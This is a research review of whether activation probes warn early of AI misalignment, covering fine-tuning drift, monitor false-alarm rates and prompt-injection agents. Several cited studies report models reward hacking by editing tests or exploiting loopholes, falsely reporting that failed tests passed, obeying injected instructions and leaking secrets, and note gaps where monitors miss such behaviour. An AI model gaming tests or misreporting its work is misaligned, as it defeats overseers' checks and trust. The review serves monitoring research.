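Training loss measures how badly the model predicts the answers in its training data. Developers already record it, but it is a weak sign of misalignment because it normally falls as a model learns any dataset, good or bad. The choice of traits also mattered. A monitor using seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and monitors using random directions missed 43.9%.

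The prediction method also mattered a lot. With the same seven traits, ridge regression, a linear method, missed 16.6% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of the safe ones. Gradient-boosted trees, which had a higher AUROC than the random forest on the calibration data, missed 2.3% of the dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of the safe ones. The random forest's very low false alarm rate may therefore be partly due to luck.

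The monitor also needs labelled examples of training that went wrong. When the researchers removed all harmful-advice datasets from the calibration data and tested the monitor on them, it missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints. It missed 68.0% when they also removed a dataset that encourages reckless sports, probably because three of the four models then had almost no dangerous checkpoints for the monitor to learn from.

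None of the alternatives in the comparison measured output probabilities on fixed prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether activations are better than an output signal that needs about as little compute.

### How often the alarm comes first

The model became dangerous in 24 of the 36 runs. The alarm came before the behavioural threshold in four of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps and the median was zero. Individual alarms ranged from 20 steps early to 10 steps late.

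All the early alarms came during training on risky financial advice. The monitor raised the alarm 10 steps early in each of the three Llama runs and 20 steps early in one Qwen run. These early alarms account for all five false positives, because they flagged checkpoints that were still below the threshold. The monitor raised no alarms in the 12 runs that stayed safe throughout.

The monitor gives no early warning partly because Nghiem and colleagues trained it to estimate the current share of misaligned answers. A perfect monitor's estimate would cross 6% at the same checkpoint as the actual share. A monitor trained to predict the share at a later checkpoint might warn earlier, if the activations contain the necessary information.

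The measurements were also too coarse to detect a short lead. Checkpoints were ten steps apart. With 72 answers, the standard error of a 6% share is about 2.8 percentage points, so chance alone could make the behaviour appear to cross the threshold one checkpoint early or late.

The monitor's main practical benefit is that it takes little compute. It runs 115 prompts through the model without generating any text, while the behavioural test requires the model to write answers and another model to grade them. A team might have enough compute to run the behavioural test only every 100 steps but the monitor every ten. If the model became dangerous at step 110, the monitor could detect this 90 steps before the next behavioural test, even though the activations shifted no earlier than the behaviour.

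There may be even less time for a warning if training changes all the weights, as full fine-tuning does. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Drift accumulated over about 60 steps with LoRA, but with full fine-tuning it levelled off by step 10, the first checkpoint the researchers measured.

### Drift during harmless training

Training on harmless data can also move the activations a long way. To measure this, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each prompt in the reckless sports dataset. They fine-tuned each model on the dangerous answers in some runs and on the safe answers in others, using the same prompts and settings. This produced 24 runs and 312 checkpoints.

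After training on dangerous answers, the models gave misaligned answers to between 7.4% and 26.4% of the test questions, compared with at most 0.46% after training on safe ones. However, activation drift in the safe runs was 72% as large as in the dangerous runs for Llama and 65% as large for Qwen. The seven-trait monitor mostly distinguished the two, missing 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagging 0.9% of the safe ones. The checkpoints it missed were all close to the threshold, with misaligned answers to between 6.06% and 8.33% of the questions.

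The size of the drift is even less useful in longer training. During training on 5,000 harmless instruction examples, an alarm based only on drift along the main direction flagged about 69% of checkpoints, although the share of misaligned answers never rose above 6%.

Harmless training can also change behaviour. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models on mathematics and programming and measured 15 aspects of alignment, from refusal to self-preservation. Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points, raising about as many as it lowered. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions changed them by only 1.5 points.

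The researchers then measured how clearly each model's activations separated positive and negative examples of seven concepts:

separation ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after training / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before training.

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for the two kinds of example, so a ratio below 1 means that training has moved the two averages closer together. Changes in this ratio correlated strongly with changes in behaviour, at 0.81 for refusal and −0.95 for power-seeking. The weakest correlation was 0.57, for coordination with other AI systems. Because the signs differ, an operator who saw a ratio rise would need earlier labelled examples to know whether the change was good or bad.

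The correlations compare activations and behaviour in the same trained models, so they don't show whether activations drift before behaviour changes. At the intermediate checkpoints, some behaviours, such as sycophancy, got worse early in training and then partly recovered, while the activations kept moving further from their starting point. A warning signal based on that distance would have kept rising while those behaviours improved.

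### When reasoning hides the drift

Activations can reveal a change that ordinary behavioural tests miss. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B, which can answer immediately or reason in writing first. The training data were answers to 6,000 medical questions, and Kaplan varied the share of harmful answers from 0% to 100%. Kaplan tested whether the model would decline offers of more resources, access or influence than a task required, and measured drift in its activations using Nghiem and colleagues' published code.

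The table compares each version with one trained only on correct answers. It shows drift along the power-seeking direction as a percentage of the fully harmful version's drift, and the fall in aligned answers in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training data | Drift in activations | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 4.7 | 0.0 |
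| 50% | 49% | 15.0 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 71% | 30.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 94% | 36.1 | 8.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 42.9 | 12.1 |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable in behaviour from the one trained on correct answers, although its activations had moved most of the way towards those of the fully harmful version. But a behavioural test with reasoning off revealed the change just as well, since the fall in aligned answers was 71% of its maximum. In this case, testers didn't need access to activations as long as they knew to switch off the reasoning.

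In a separate experiment with 75% harmful data, allowing just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the problem, reducing the fall in aligned answers from 20.9 points to 4.7. Kaplan found no sign that the model was planning to misbehave and then concealing it, since its reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers. Reasoning may have had this effect because the training examples contained none, so they mainly changed how the model answers immediately.

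Training on correct medical advice alone didn't make the model's behaviour less aligned, but it moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful answers then moved it. Kaplan calls the activation readings "sensitive but not specific" and therefore compares each harmful version with a matched harmless one. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could also change a reading by about 20% of the full shift, so the 20% drift at the lowest dose in the table is barely distinguishable from noise.

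The experiment varies the amount of harmful data and shows that activations can reveal training effects too weak for a test with reasoning to detect. Because it measures only the finished models, it does not show whether activations change at an earlier checkpoint than behaviour does.

### Signs of reward hacking before it becomes common

The longest delays between activation drift and behaviour change come from reinforcement learning. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder 14B to solve programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. They used a complete set of tests, separate from the reward, to check whether solutions really worked.

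The researchers expected the model to develop three abilities before it cheated regularly: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it, and finding a way to exploit the difference between the two. They tracked these abilities in two main ways.

For direct questioning, they asked every checkpoint to assess the same candidate solutions to the same problems. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5 for each ability. For the activation signal, they used the same prompts but recorded the residual stream at the last token before the answer. They then built a difference-of-means direction for each ability at each layer, comparing cases that scored 4 or 5 with cases that scored 0 or 1.

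The researchers took all the scores and activations for these directions from step 200, then projected the activations of earlier checkpoints onto the same directions. They counted hacking as sustained once at least 25% of the model's own solutions cheated in each of two consecutive evaluations, which happened at about step 164.

| Ability | Appears in activations | Appears in direct questioning | Lead over sustained hacking (activations, questioning) |
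|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | Step 22 | Step 27 | 142, 137 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | Step 43 | Step 47 | 121, 117 |
| Identifying a way to cheat | Step 96 | Step 103 | 68, 61 |

The activations changed only four to seven steps before the model's answers did, so someone who could only question the model, without seeing its internals, would still have had most of the warning. The gap also depends on the threshold for deciding that an ability has "appeared" in each signal, and a slightly different threshold could remove it.

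The activation result also relies on hindsight. The directions were built at step 200, when sustained hacking was already well under way, so a team watching the model at step 96 couldn't have used them. The team might be able to reuse directions from an earlier run, but that would need its own test. Direct questioning relies less on hindsight because the questions don't depend on a later checkpoint, although the researchers did need to know what kind of cheating to ask about.

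The two signals are not independent, because the scores used to build the directions came from the model's own answers to the questions. The activation signal is therefore partly a prediction of what the model will say if it finishes answering.

The warning comes before frequent cheating, but not necessarily before the first case. In one example Beigi and colleagues followed through training, the model was already using the object that equals anything at step 40, and its reasoning described the solution as correct. By step 140, it acknowledged that the trick didn't solve the problem but submitted it anyway because the tests would accept it. By the researchers' measure, the model began identifying a way to cheat between these steps.

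The researchers' best evidence for forecasting also comes from questioning. They calculated a questioning score, the share of known cheating solutions for which the model's answers scored at least 4 on all three abilities. It passed 35% at about step 124, 40 steps before sustained hacking. The score also helped predict later cheating beyond what the current rate of cheating could predict. Checkpoints that cheated in fewer than 5% of solutions but had a high score averaged 37% cheating 20 steps later, while those that already cheated 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score reached only 25%. The researchers don't report a similar forecast from activations.

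The score can stay high after the misbehaviour has mostly stopped. When the researchers switched to the complete tests at step 180, cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the questioning score stayed at about 73%. The model could still recognise the loopholes, a skill that is also useful for reviewing code. When they switched back to the flawed tests 80 steps later, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. An alarm based on this score would have misdescribed the model's behaviour at the time but correctly indicated how easily the cheating could return.

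Monitoring activations may have a clearer advantage over monitoring the reasoning a model writes as it solves a problem. This reasoning left out about a third of the loophole knowledge that direct questioning revealed. The activation signal was still high in cases where the model mentioned an ability only when questioned. A monitor that reads the model's ordinary work could therefore miss a risk that both activations and direct questions reveal.

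### Can the drift cause the behaviour?

A drift that merely accompanies misalignment would be an unreliable warning, because the two could separate under different training. Bakman and colleagues tested whether the drift itself could produce misaligned answers. They calculated the average change that fine-tuning caused at the last token of the training prompts, for every layer l:

sˡ = average of (hˡ after fine-tuning − hˡ before fine-tuning).

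Adding a multiple of sˡ to the activations of the original model, which had not been fine-tuned, produced significantly more misaligned answers to the privacy, gender-equality and physical-safety questions than adding a random vector. The shift sˡ came from prompts with appropriate answers, yet adding it caused inappropriate behaviour in a different setting.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose one layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. If fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW, the output changes by hΔW, so the outputs for two prompts with similar representations change in similar ways. The researchers found that, in the original models, questions about research data and questions about app users' data had very similar representations. The same mechanism might help explain why fine-tuning on data that resemble a model's alignment data can weaken its safety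 training.

In another test, the researchers altered the activations during fine-tuning to make the training prompts less similar to the test questions. This greatly reduced misalignment in most cases. The models still learned the training data, but less well. Their average loss was 1.32, compared with 0.94 after ordinary fine-tuning.

Beigi and colleagues also found evidence that their three directions help cause reward hacking. Removing them from the activations lowered the rate of cheating by 26 percentage points, while a separate measure of coding accuracy fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. But the model also failed the flawed tests more often, so the directions affect more than cheating.

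A shift in activations can cause misaligned answers without being detectable before they appear. The activations and the answers at a checkpoint come from the same weights, so a shift large enough to cause misaligned answers will do so at that checkpoint. Activations lead behaviour only while the shift is detectable but still too weak to change the answers, or while the model has an ability that it doesn't yet use. This may be why the lead was so short in supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the bad answers directly, and longer in reinforcement learning, where the model learned about the loopholes before it exploited them regularly.

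### Tracking the weights instead

Developers could also monitor the weights, without running any prompts. Earlier researchers had reported that the direction of the weight updates changed sharply as emergent misalignment began. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested weight monitoring on Qwen2.5 14B by fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and repeating the experiment in the opposite order.

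To look for such a change, they compared the LoRA weights v at step t with those five steps before and after:

cosine similarity of (v at t + 5 − v at t) and (v at t − 5 − v at t).

The measure is −1 when training moves the weights in a straight line and +1 when they reverse direction. It spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with the change in misaligned answers and did not recur in later phases. The measure fluctuated throughout training on both safe and risky advice.

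This result is evidence against one signal in the weights of one model, not against activation drift in general. The signal measures turns in the path of training, so it can miss a model that moves steadily towards misalignment. Simple summaries of the weights also did badly in Nghiem and colleagues' comparison. The overall size of the LoRA update missed 50.2% of dangerous checkpoints, although using a separate size for each layer reduced this to 17.1%.

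Rao and colleagues also found that differences in answer length can affect the behaviour that such signals are supposed to predict. Training on 40 examples of safe advice at first seemed to cure the misaligned model, and further risky training didn't bring the misalignment back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, risky training could misalign the model again. Differences in length could affect activations as well, so a study that compares drift under safe and harmful training needs answers of similar length in both datasets.

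## How early does the warning come within a single response or task?

For AI agents, the clear warning usually comes just before the harmful action, and probes are much less accurate when predicting even one step further ahead. A text classifier trained on the same examples and given the text up to the same point usually does about as well as the probe. Activations have sometimes given an earlier signal than text, but the lead was small or depended on the model.

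### The same stopping point

Suppose a model writes a 500-token answer. A probe raises an alarm at token 100, and a language model that judges finished answers raises one at token 500. The probe's 400-token lead doesn't show that activations give an earlier warning than text, because a monitor reading the text as it was written might have raised the alarm at token 50. In a fair comparison, both monitors stop at the same token or step. Gao calls the text available at that point the "same-horizon observable". Both monitors should also learn from the same labelled examples.

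An early warning also doesn't help if the monitor gives the same warning when nothing bad follows. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) studied prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page for an agent to read. It used AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Sinha first trained a probe to distinguish runs that ended in a harmful action from all other runs. The probe flagged all 141 harmful runs of Qwen2.5 7B before the action, but it also flagged all 99 runs in which the agent read an injection and ignored it, so it had learned to detect the attack rather than predict whether the agent would obey.

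Sinha then trained new monitors only on the steps before the action in runs with an injection. The text classifier simply weighted words and word pairs by how often they occurred. The table gives AUROCs first for tasks that also appeared in the training data, then for new tasks.

| Model | Probe, familiar tasks | Text, familiar tasks | Probe, new tasks | Text, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.853 | 0.855 | 0.795 | 0.780 |
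| Mistral 7B | 0.896 | 0.945 | 0.856 | 0.806 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

Text predicted behaviour as well as the probe or better, except on new tasks, where the probe was level or slightly ahead. The signal was available up to two steps before the action, the longest lead possible in runs of three steps. When Sinha asked Qwen to forecast its own behaviour, the AUROC was only 0.615, so training examples mattered much more than access to activations.

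### How much is still open?

No monitor can predict an outcome that still depends on chance. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how much an agent's outcome is open after it reads an injection. They replayed each run up to that moment and let the agent continue several times. If p(s) is the chance that the agent obeys from state s, and p̄ is the average over all states, the share of the variation that is already fixed is

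V = Var[p(s)] / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

For example, if the agent obeys 90% of the time in half of the states and 10% of the time in the other half, V is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. For Qwen3 8B, V was 0.91 when the model acted without written reasoning and 0.62 when it reasoned first. This limit applies to every monitor that stops reading at the injection, whether it uses text or activations.

The rest of the decision forms gradually. Jia and colleagues cut the agent's reasoning short at different points and sampled new continuations from each. On the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning settled 36% of what had been undecided, the first half settled 55%, and the first 70% settled 62%.

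Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that probes would beat text monitors during the first 20% of the reasoning, but the prediction failed in all five settings. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.07 below to 0.03 above that of a word-based classifier. Results varied more for language models that read the reasoning without any training for the task. The cheaper models missed much of what the agent had already decided, while stronger ones came close to the best possible score.

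A warning can also come earlier simply because the prompt is laid out differently. In the usual layout, the newest tool result comes near the end of the prompt, and a probe approached its best accuracy only at the very end. When Jia and colleagues moved the list of available tools after that result, the probe approached its best accuracy 30% of the way through the text on banking tasks. The earlier warning would give an operator almost no extra time, because a model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything.

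### Reward hacking while the model writes

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tracked an activation signal token by token. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B on ordinary instructions mixed with examples of reward hacking, which made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the data.

They passed activations from the last four layers through sparse autoencoders, and trained a linear classifier for each layer to tell the 0% version from the 100% version. For token t and layer l, the classifier gives a probability p(t, l). The monitor averages these over all T tokens and L layers,

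P = (1 / LT) Σ p(t, l),

and raises an alarm if P is at least 0.5. On the four mixed versions, which the classifiers had not seen in training, its alarms agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers. F1, a score that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was between 0.76 and 0.95.

The timing differed between models. When the models reasoned in writing, the signal in Llama was high early and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon, when 5% or 10% of the training examples were hacking examples, the signal rose late, but it was more even when the share was higher. These patterns were similar for reasoning lengths from 64 to 512 tokens. An alarm rule tuned to early tokens might therefore work on Llama but miss the signal in Qwen.

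Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that activations give an earlier signal than outputs. However, they did not run a text monitor on the same unfinished reasoning, and they gave GPT-4o only completed answers. Their alarm averages over the entire reasoning, so it can go off before the final answer but only once the reasoning is finished.

The early signal in Llama may reflect fine-tuning rather than predict cheating. The classifiers learned to identify which version of the model had produced an activation, not which answers were hacks, so the fine-tuned model's honest answers could also score high at the first tokens. Comparing honest and cheating answers from the same version of a model would help to settle this.

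Signs of a wrong answer are also strongest at different points in different models. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used probes to predict wrong answers from a model's activations at each step of reasoning. In Qwen2.5 3B, the gap in probe score between right and wrong attempts was largest at the first step, at 0.41. In Qwen2.5 7B, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as the reasoning went on.

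### Predicting a harmful answer from unfinished reasoning

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave open reasoning models harmful requests and predicted whether the final answer would be safe. The written reasoning could be misleading, since it sometimes described a request as illegal before the model answered it anyway.

The main comparison stopped every monitor at the same point, after the complete reasoning but before the answer. On three collections of harmful requests, a linear probe on a 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 69 to 74 out of 100. GPT-4.1 nano, reading the text, scored 51 to 55, and a text classifier fine-tuned for the task scored 32 to 65. Human readers also did worse than the probe in a small test.

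The probe's advantage was smaller when measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which doesn't depend on a single threshold. For a reasoning model based on Llama 8B, the best text classifier scored higher than the probe, 61 to 54.

Chan and colleagues tested early prediction by stopping the probe partway through the model's reasoning. The probe's F1 was about 50 before the model had written any reasoning and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by the end. The probe needed about half of the reasoning to be reliable. Probes trained on complete reasoning predicted later answers better than probes trained to look ahead. The researchers suggest that the early reasoning may largely determine whether the model complies.

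On unfinished reasoning, they tested only probes, so the probes' lead over text-based methods at earlier points is unknown. They also didn't try the simple word-based classifiers that matched probes in the agent experiments. Whether probes or text classifiers work better may depend on the model. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), a study of reasoning models that give in to a user's wrong suggestion, probes beat text classifiers by 15.2% on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but text classifiers did better by 8.7% on Falcon-H1R.

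### Agents about to break a rule

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how quickly a forecast becomes less accurate the earlier it is made before the act. One agent held a secret, such as a password-like token, that its operator had told it never to share. A second agent asked for the secret for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refused several times and then gave in.

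The probe used activations at the last token of the input, before the agent wrote anything. Raghav compared each step only with others from the same scenario and round, so a monitor that had learned only that leaks come early would have an AUROC of 0.5. The table gives the probe's AUROC on scenarios that were not in its training data.

| What the probe has to predict | Qwen3 32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
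| The agent will leak the secret in this step | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| The agent will leak it in the next step | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| The agent will leak it in this round or the next | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| The agent will leak it at some point | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The warning comes early enough to stop a message before the agent writes it, but it hardly helps identify which agent will eventually give in. On separate test runs with Qwen, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98 for the current step. A word-based classifier trained on the same steps reached 0.96, and a commercial text monitor with no training on the task reached 0.75. As in Sinha's experiment, training on the task made more difference than using activations instead of text.

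When Raghav replayed the same steps under a rule that allowed the agent to share the secret, the probe's typical score did not change. The probe was therefore mostly predicting disclosure rather than a rule violation.

*The Agent Knew* used four open models in tasks where one fact decides whether an action is authorised. At several moments in these tasks, it compared an activation readout, a text classifier trained on the same development data, and an untrained language model that read the agent's reasoning. These are the AUROCs for forecasting an unauthorised action.

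| Moment and comparison | Activations | Trained text classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent reads the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Just before the action, compared with the agent's other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Just before the action, compared with the same action when authorised | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| Just before the action, all comparisons together | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

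The activation monitor led by a statistically significant margin just after the decisive fact appeared, before the agent had written a plan. This is the best evidence for an earlier internal signal when monitors are compared at the same stopping point, but an AUROC of 0.580 is too close to guessing to be much use alone. The text monitor did better while the agent was writing its plan, with a lead of 0.05 two actions before the violation. By the time of the decision, all three monitors were about equally good overall.

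Activations forecast false reports better when the instructions told the agent not to mention permissions in its reasoning. Just before the report, the AUROC for activations was 0.809 with that instruction and 0.674 without it, while the language model's barely changed (0.652 with and 0.654 without). The trained text classifier reached 0.777 with the instruction, and its difference from activations could be due to chance.

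### A state that builds up over many turns

The warnings described so far come a few steps ahead at most. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a slower signal in agents that keep failing at a task. They had models write stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano, going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The researchers call the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story the "task badness" direction.

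To check the direction, they told a model that its fix had failed N times and that the test had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with N and levelled off at about ten failures. It didn't rise comparably with M.

They then gave Qwen3.6 27B a coding task with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by editing them. Over the ten turns before a hack, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the length of the activation vector. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The two sets of runs separated about five turns before the hack.

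This warning comes earlier than in the other agent studies, but it is less reliable. The size of the rise separated 48 cheating runs from 48 runs without cheating with an AUROC of 0.77. The level itself was a poor alarm, since 73% of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which other runs cheated. The analysis also chose which turns to compare by counting back from the hack, or from the typical hack turn in runs without one, and a live monitor would not have that reference point.

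Steering the activations gave evidence that the state contributes to cheating. On a task where Qwen cheated 97% of the time, subtracting the task-badness direction at a strength of 0.25 reduced this to 39%, while a random direction had no effect. On another task, adding task badness raised cheating from 41% to 87%. Subtracting at a strength of 0.5 stopped the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed. The changes that worked were about ten times larger than the natural rise, so natural changes in this state probably explain only part of the cheating.

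The results were weaker in other models. In Gemma 4 31B, task badness rose before hacks on the impossible coding task, and steering changed the cheating rate on that task but not on a business task. In gpt-oss-20b, task badness was equally high in runs that cheated and runs that failed honestly. Subtracting the task badness direction lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but subtracting one of two random directions lowered it to less than 1%.

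Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did not test whether a count of failures in the transcript would predict hacks equally well. It would probably capture some of the signal, because task badness rises with the stated number of failures. But task badness levels off and can also fall, as it did from 6.5% to 0.8% after Qwen tampered with the tests. A running total of failures can't fall, though a text monitor could detect the same change from the latest test result.

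A fair test would predict cheating from the turn number, the failure count and the latest result, then check whether adding task badness improves the prediction. The steering results can't replace this test, because an internal state may cause cheating and still be easy to infer from the transcript.

### A robot with a blocked view

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied an input shift that was known in advance. They tested OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Covering part of the simulated camera image with a black rectangle cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. This is a failure of competence, not misalignment, but it raises the same question of how early a warning comes.

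Within failed runs with the rectangle, a probe on one layer identified the last 15 steps before each failure with an AUROC of 0.972. An output signal, which measured how much the robot's actions varied when the image changed slightly, had an AUROC of 0.496. The probe's AUROC is probably inflated, because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed.

Without retraining, the probe reached only 0.689 when the researchers shifted the camera image sideways or vertically instead of covering it. A third change, to the colours, caused no failures in 100 runs, so it could not test the probe. That result is odd, since 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images failed. Still, an alarm for any input shift could have gone off in all 100 colour-changed runs, and every one of those alarms would have been false.

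The probe also raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run on unaltered images. Some may have been correct, because the robot often failed on these too, but stopping the robot at every warning would have interrupted a lot of normal work. Mahato and Ren did not test a monitor that used only the camera images. Such a monitor could have detected the black rectangle in the first frame, long before the robot failed, but it would also have needed to identify the 17% of runs that succeeded anyway.

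## Does the warning hold up when false alarms must be rare and conditions change?

The warning often fails under these conditions. A monitor that ranks cases well can be useless as an alarm if misaligned responses are very rare, and a probe can stop working when developers fine-tune the model whose activations it reads. AI companies nevertheless use activation probes, mainly as a first filter that takes little compute and passes suspicious cases to a text monitor.

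### A hundred bad responses in a million

Suppose a model writes a million responses, of which 100 are misaligned, and a monitor has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor catches 95 of the misaligned responses but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 840 hours.

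If π is the share of responses that are misaligned, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

When π is tiny, the false positive rate f matters far more than the recall r. Raising recall to 100% would add only five correct alarms, while lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be correct at 95% recall, the monitor could flag at most about one in 10,500 harmless responses.

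The problem is much smaller for a monitor that checks training checkpoints. In the fine-tuning experiments of Nghiem and colleagues, 213 of the monitor's 218 alarms were correct, because nearly half of the checkpoints were dangerous. Ordinary training would produce fewer dangerous checkpoints, but a team has far fewer checkpoints than chatbot responses to review.

### False alarms add up over a task

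An AI agent may take many steps in one task, and a monitor that checks every step gets many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of n harmless steps has a false positive rate p, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Gao calculates that a false alarm rate of 5% per step becomes 40.1% over ten steps and 64.2% over twenty. These figures assume that alarms are independent, in which case keeping the rate at 5% over ten steps would require about 0.5% per step. Real alarms are rarely independent. At 5% per step, if one odd document in the agent's context triggers the monitor at every step or not at all, the rate over ten steps stays at 5%. If no two alarms ever fall in the same task, it reaches 50%. The rate per step therefore doesn't determine the rate per task, so an operator who wants to limit interrupted tasks has to measure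 the rate per task directly.

Operators also need enough harmless cases to set the threshold. Suppose an operator sets it at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The true false positive rate can exceed α only if all m cases happened to miss the top α of harmless scores, which has a probability of (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this risk at or below δ, the operator needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

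For a 5% false positive rate with 95% confidence, this gives 59 cases. Stricter limits need many more:

| False positive rate to certify | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The example of a million responses requires roughly what the last row shows. Ten attempts at the same task count as one case here, since their scores are likely to be similar. The calculation doesn't measure recall, so a threshold can satisfy it and still be too high to catch anything.

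### Four tests with the threshold fixed in advance

Gao applied these rules to four prediction tasks. In each, Gao used one set of harmless cases to set thresholds for a text monitor, an activation monitor and a combination of the two, aiming for a false positive rate of no more than 5% or 10%. Gao then measured their false positive rates and recall on other cases.

The first task was to recognise prompts about high-stakes situations. The second was to predict whether Llama 3.2 3B would refuse a request, before it had written anything. In the third, which used AgentDojo, the monitors predicted whether a Qwen2.5 7B agent that had just read a hidden malicious instruction would carry it out. Each AgentDojo case was ten attempts at the same task, and a single alarm on a harmless attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. In the fourth, the monitors predicted whether a web-browsing agent would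 fail when working with customer-management software.

| Task and monitor | AUROC | Recall at the 5% setting (actual false positive rate) | Recall at the 10% setting (actual false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, text | 0.940 | 37.8% (0.3%) | 66.6% (5.0%) |
| High stakes, activations | 0.945 | 50.0% (1.0%) | 64.6% (2.0%) |
| High stakes, both | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
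| Refusal, text | 0.899 | 61.3% (4.7%) | 74.1% (11.8%) |
| Refusal, activations | 0.934 | 71.9% (1.8%) | 77.8% (8.7%) |
| Refusal, both | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 5.3% (2.7%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| AgentDojo, activations | 0.803 | 5.3% (0%) | 52.6% (18.7%) |
| AgentDojo, both | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| Web agent, text | 0.850 | No threshold | No threshold |
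| Web agent, activations | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |
| Web agent, both | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Activations helped on the first two tasks, especially when false alarms had to be rare. For high-stakes prompts, adding them to the text monitor raised recall by 26 percentage points at the 5% setting (95% confidence interval 15 to 43). The gain at the 10% setting was 8 points and could have been due to chance. For refusals, the gains were 11 points at the 5% setting and 4 points at the 10% setting. About a fifth of the refusal test requests also appeared in the training data, but with those requests removed, the gain at the 5% setting was still 8 points.

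The text monitors were fairly simple. The one for high-stakes prompts used only the words in the prompt, while those for refusals and AgentDojo also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Because of the information ceiling, stronger text monitors might remove the gains.

Activations added nothing on AgentDojo. Another monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had the best AUROC on this task for individual attempts (0.92), but it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting.

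A high AUROC can occur with zero recall. Suppose that 6 of 100 harmless cases score above every bad case, and the other 94 score below every bad case. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that permits only five false alarms has to lie above the sixth-highest harmless score, and therefore above every bad case. AUROC averages over all the harmless cases, while a strict threshold depends on the few with the highest scores. On AgentDojo, using ten attempts made this worse because the threshold depended on the highest-scoring harmless attempt in each case.

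Recall depended heavily on the number of attempts per case. When Gao used only one attempt per case and set new thresholds, the text monitor's recall at the 5% setting rose from 5% to 36%, and the combined monitor's rose from 3% to 14%. These figures are rough because only 14 unsafe cases were left.

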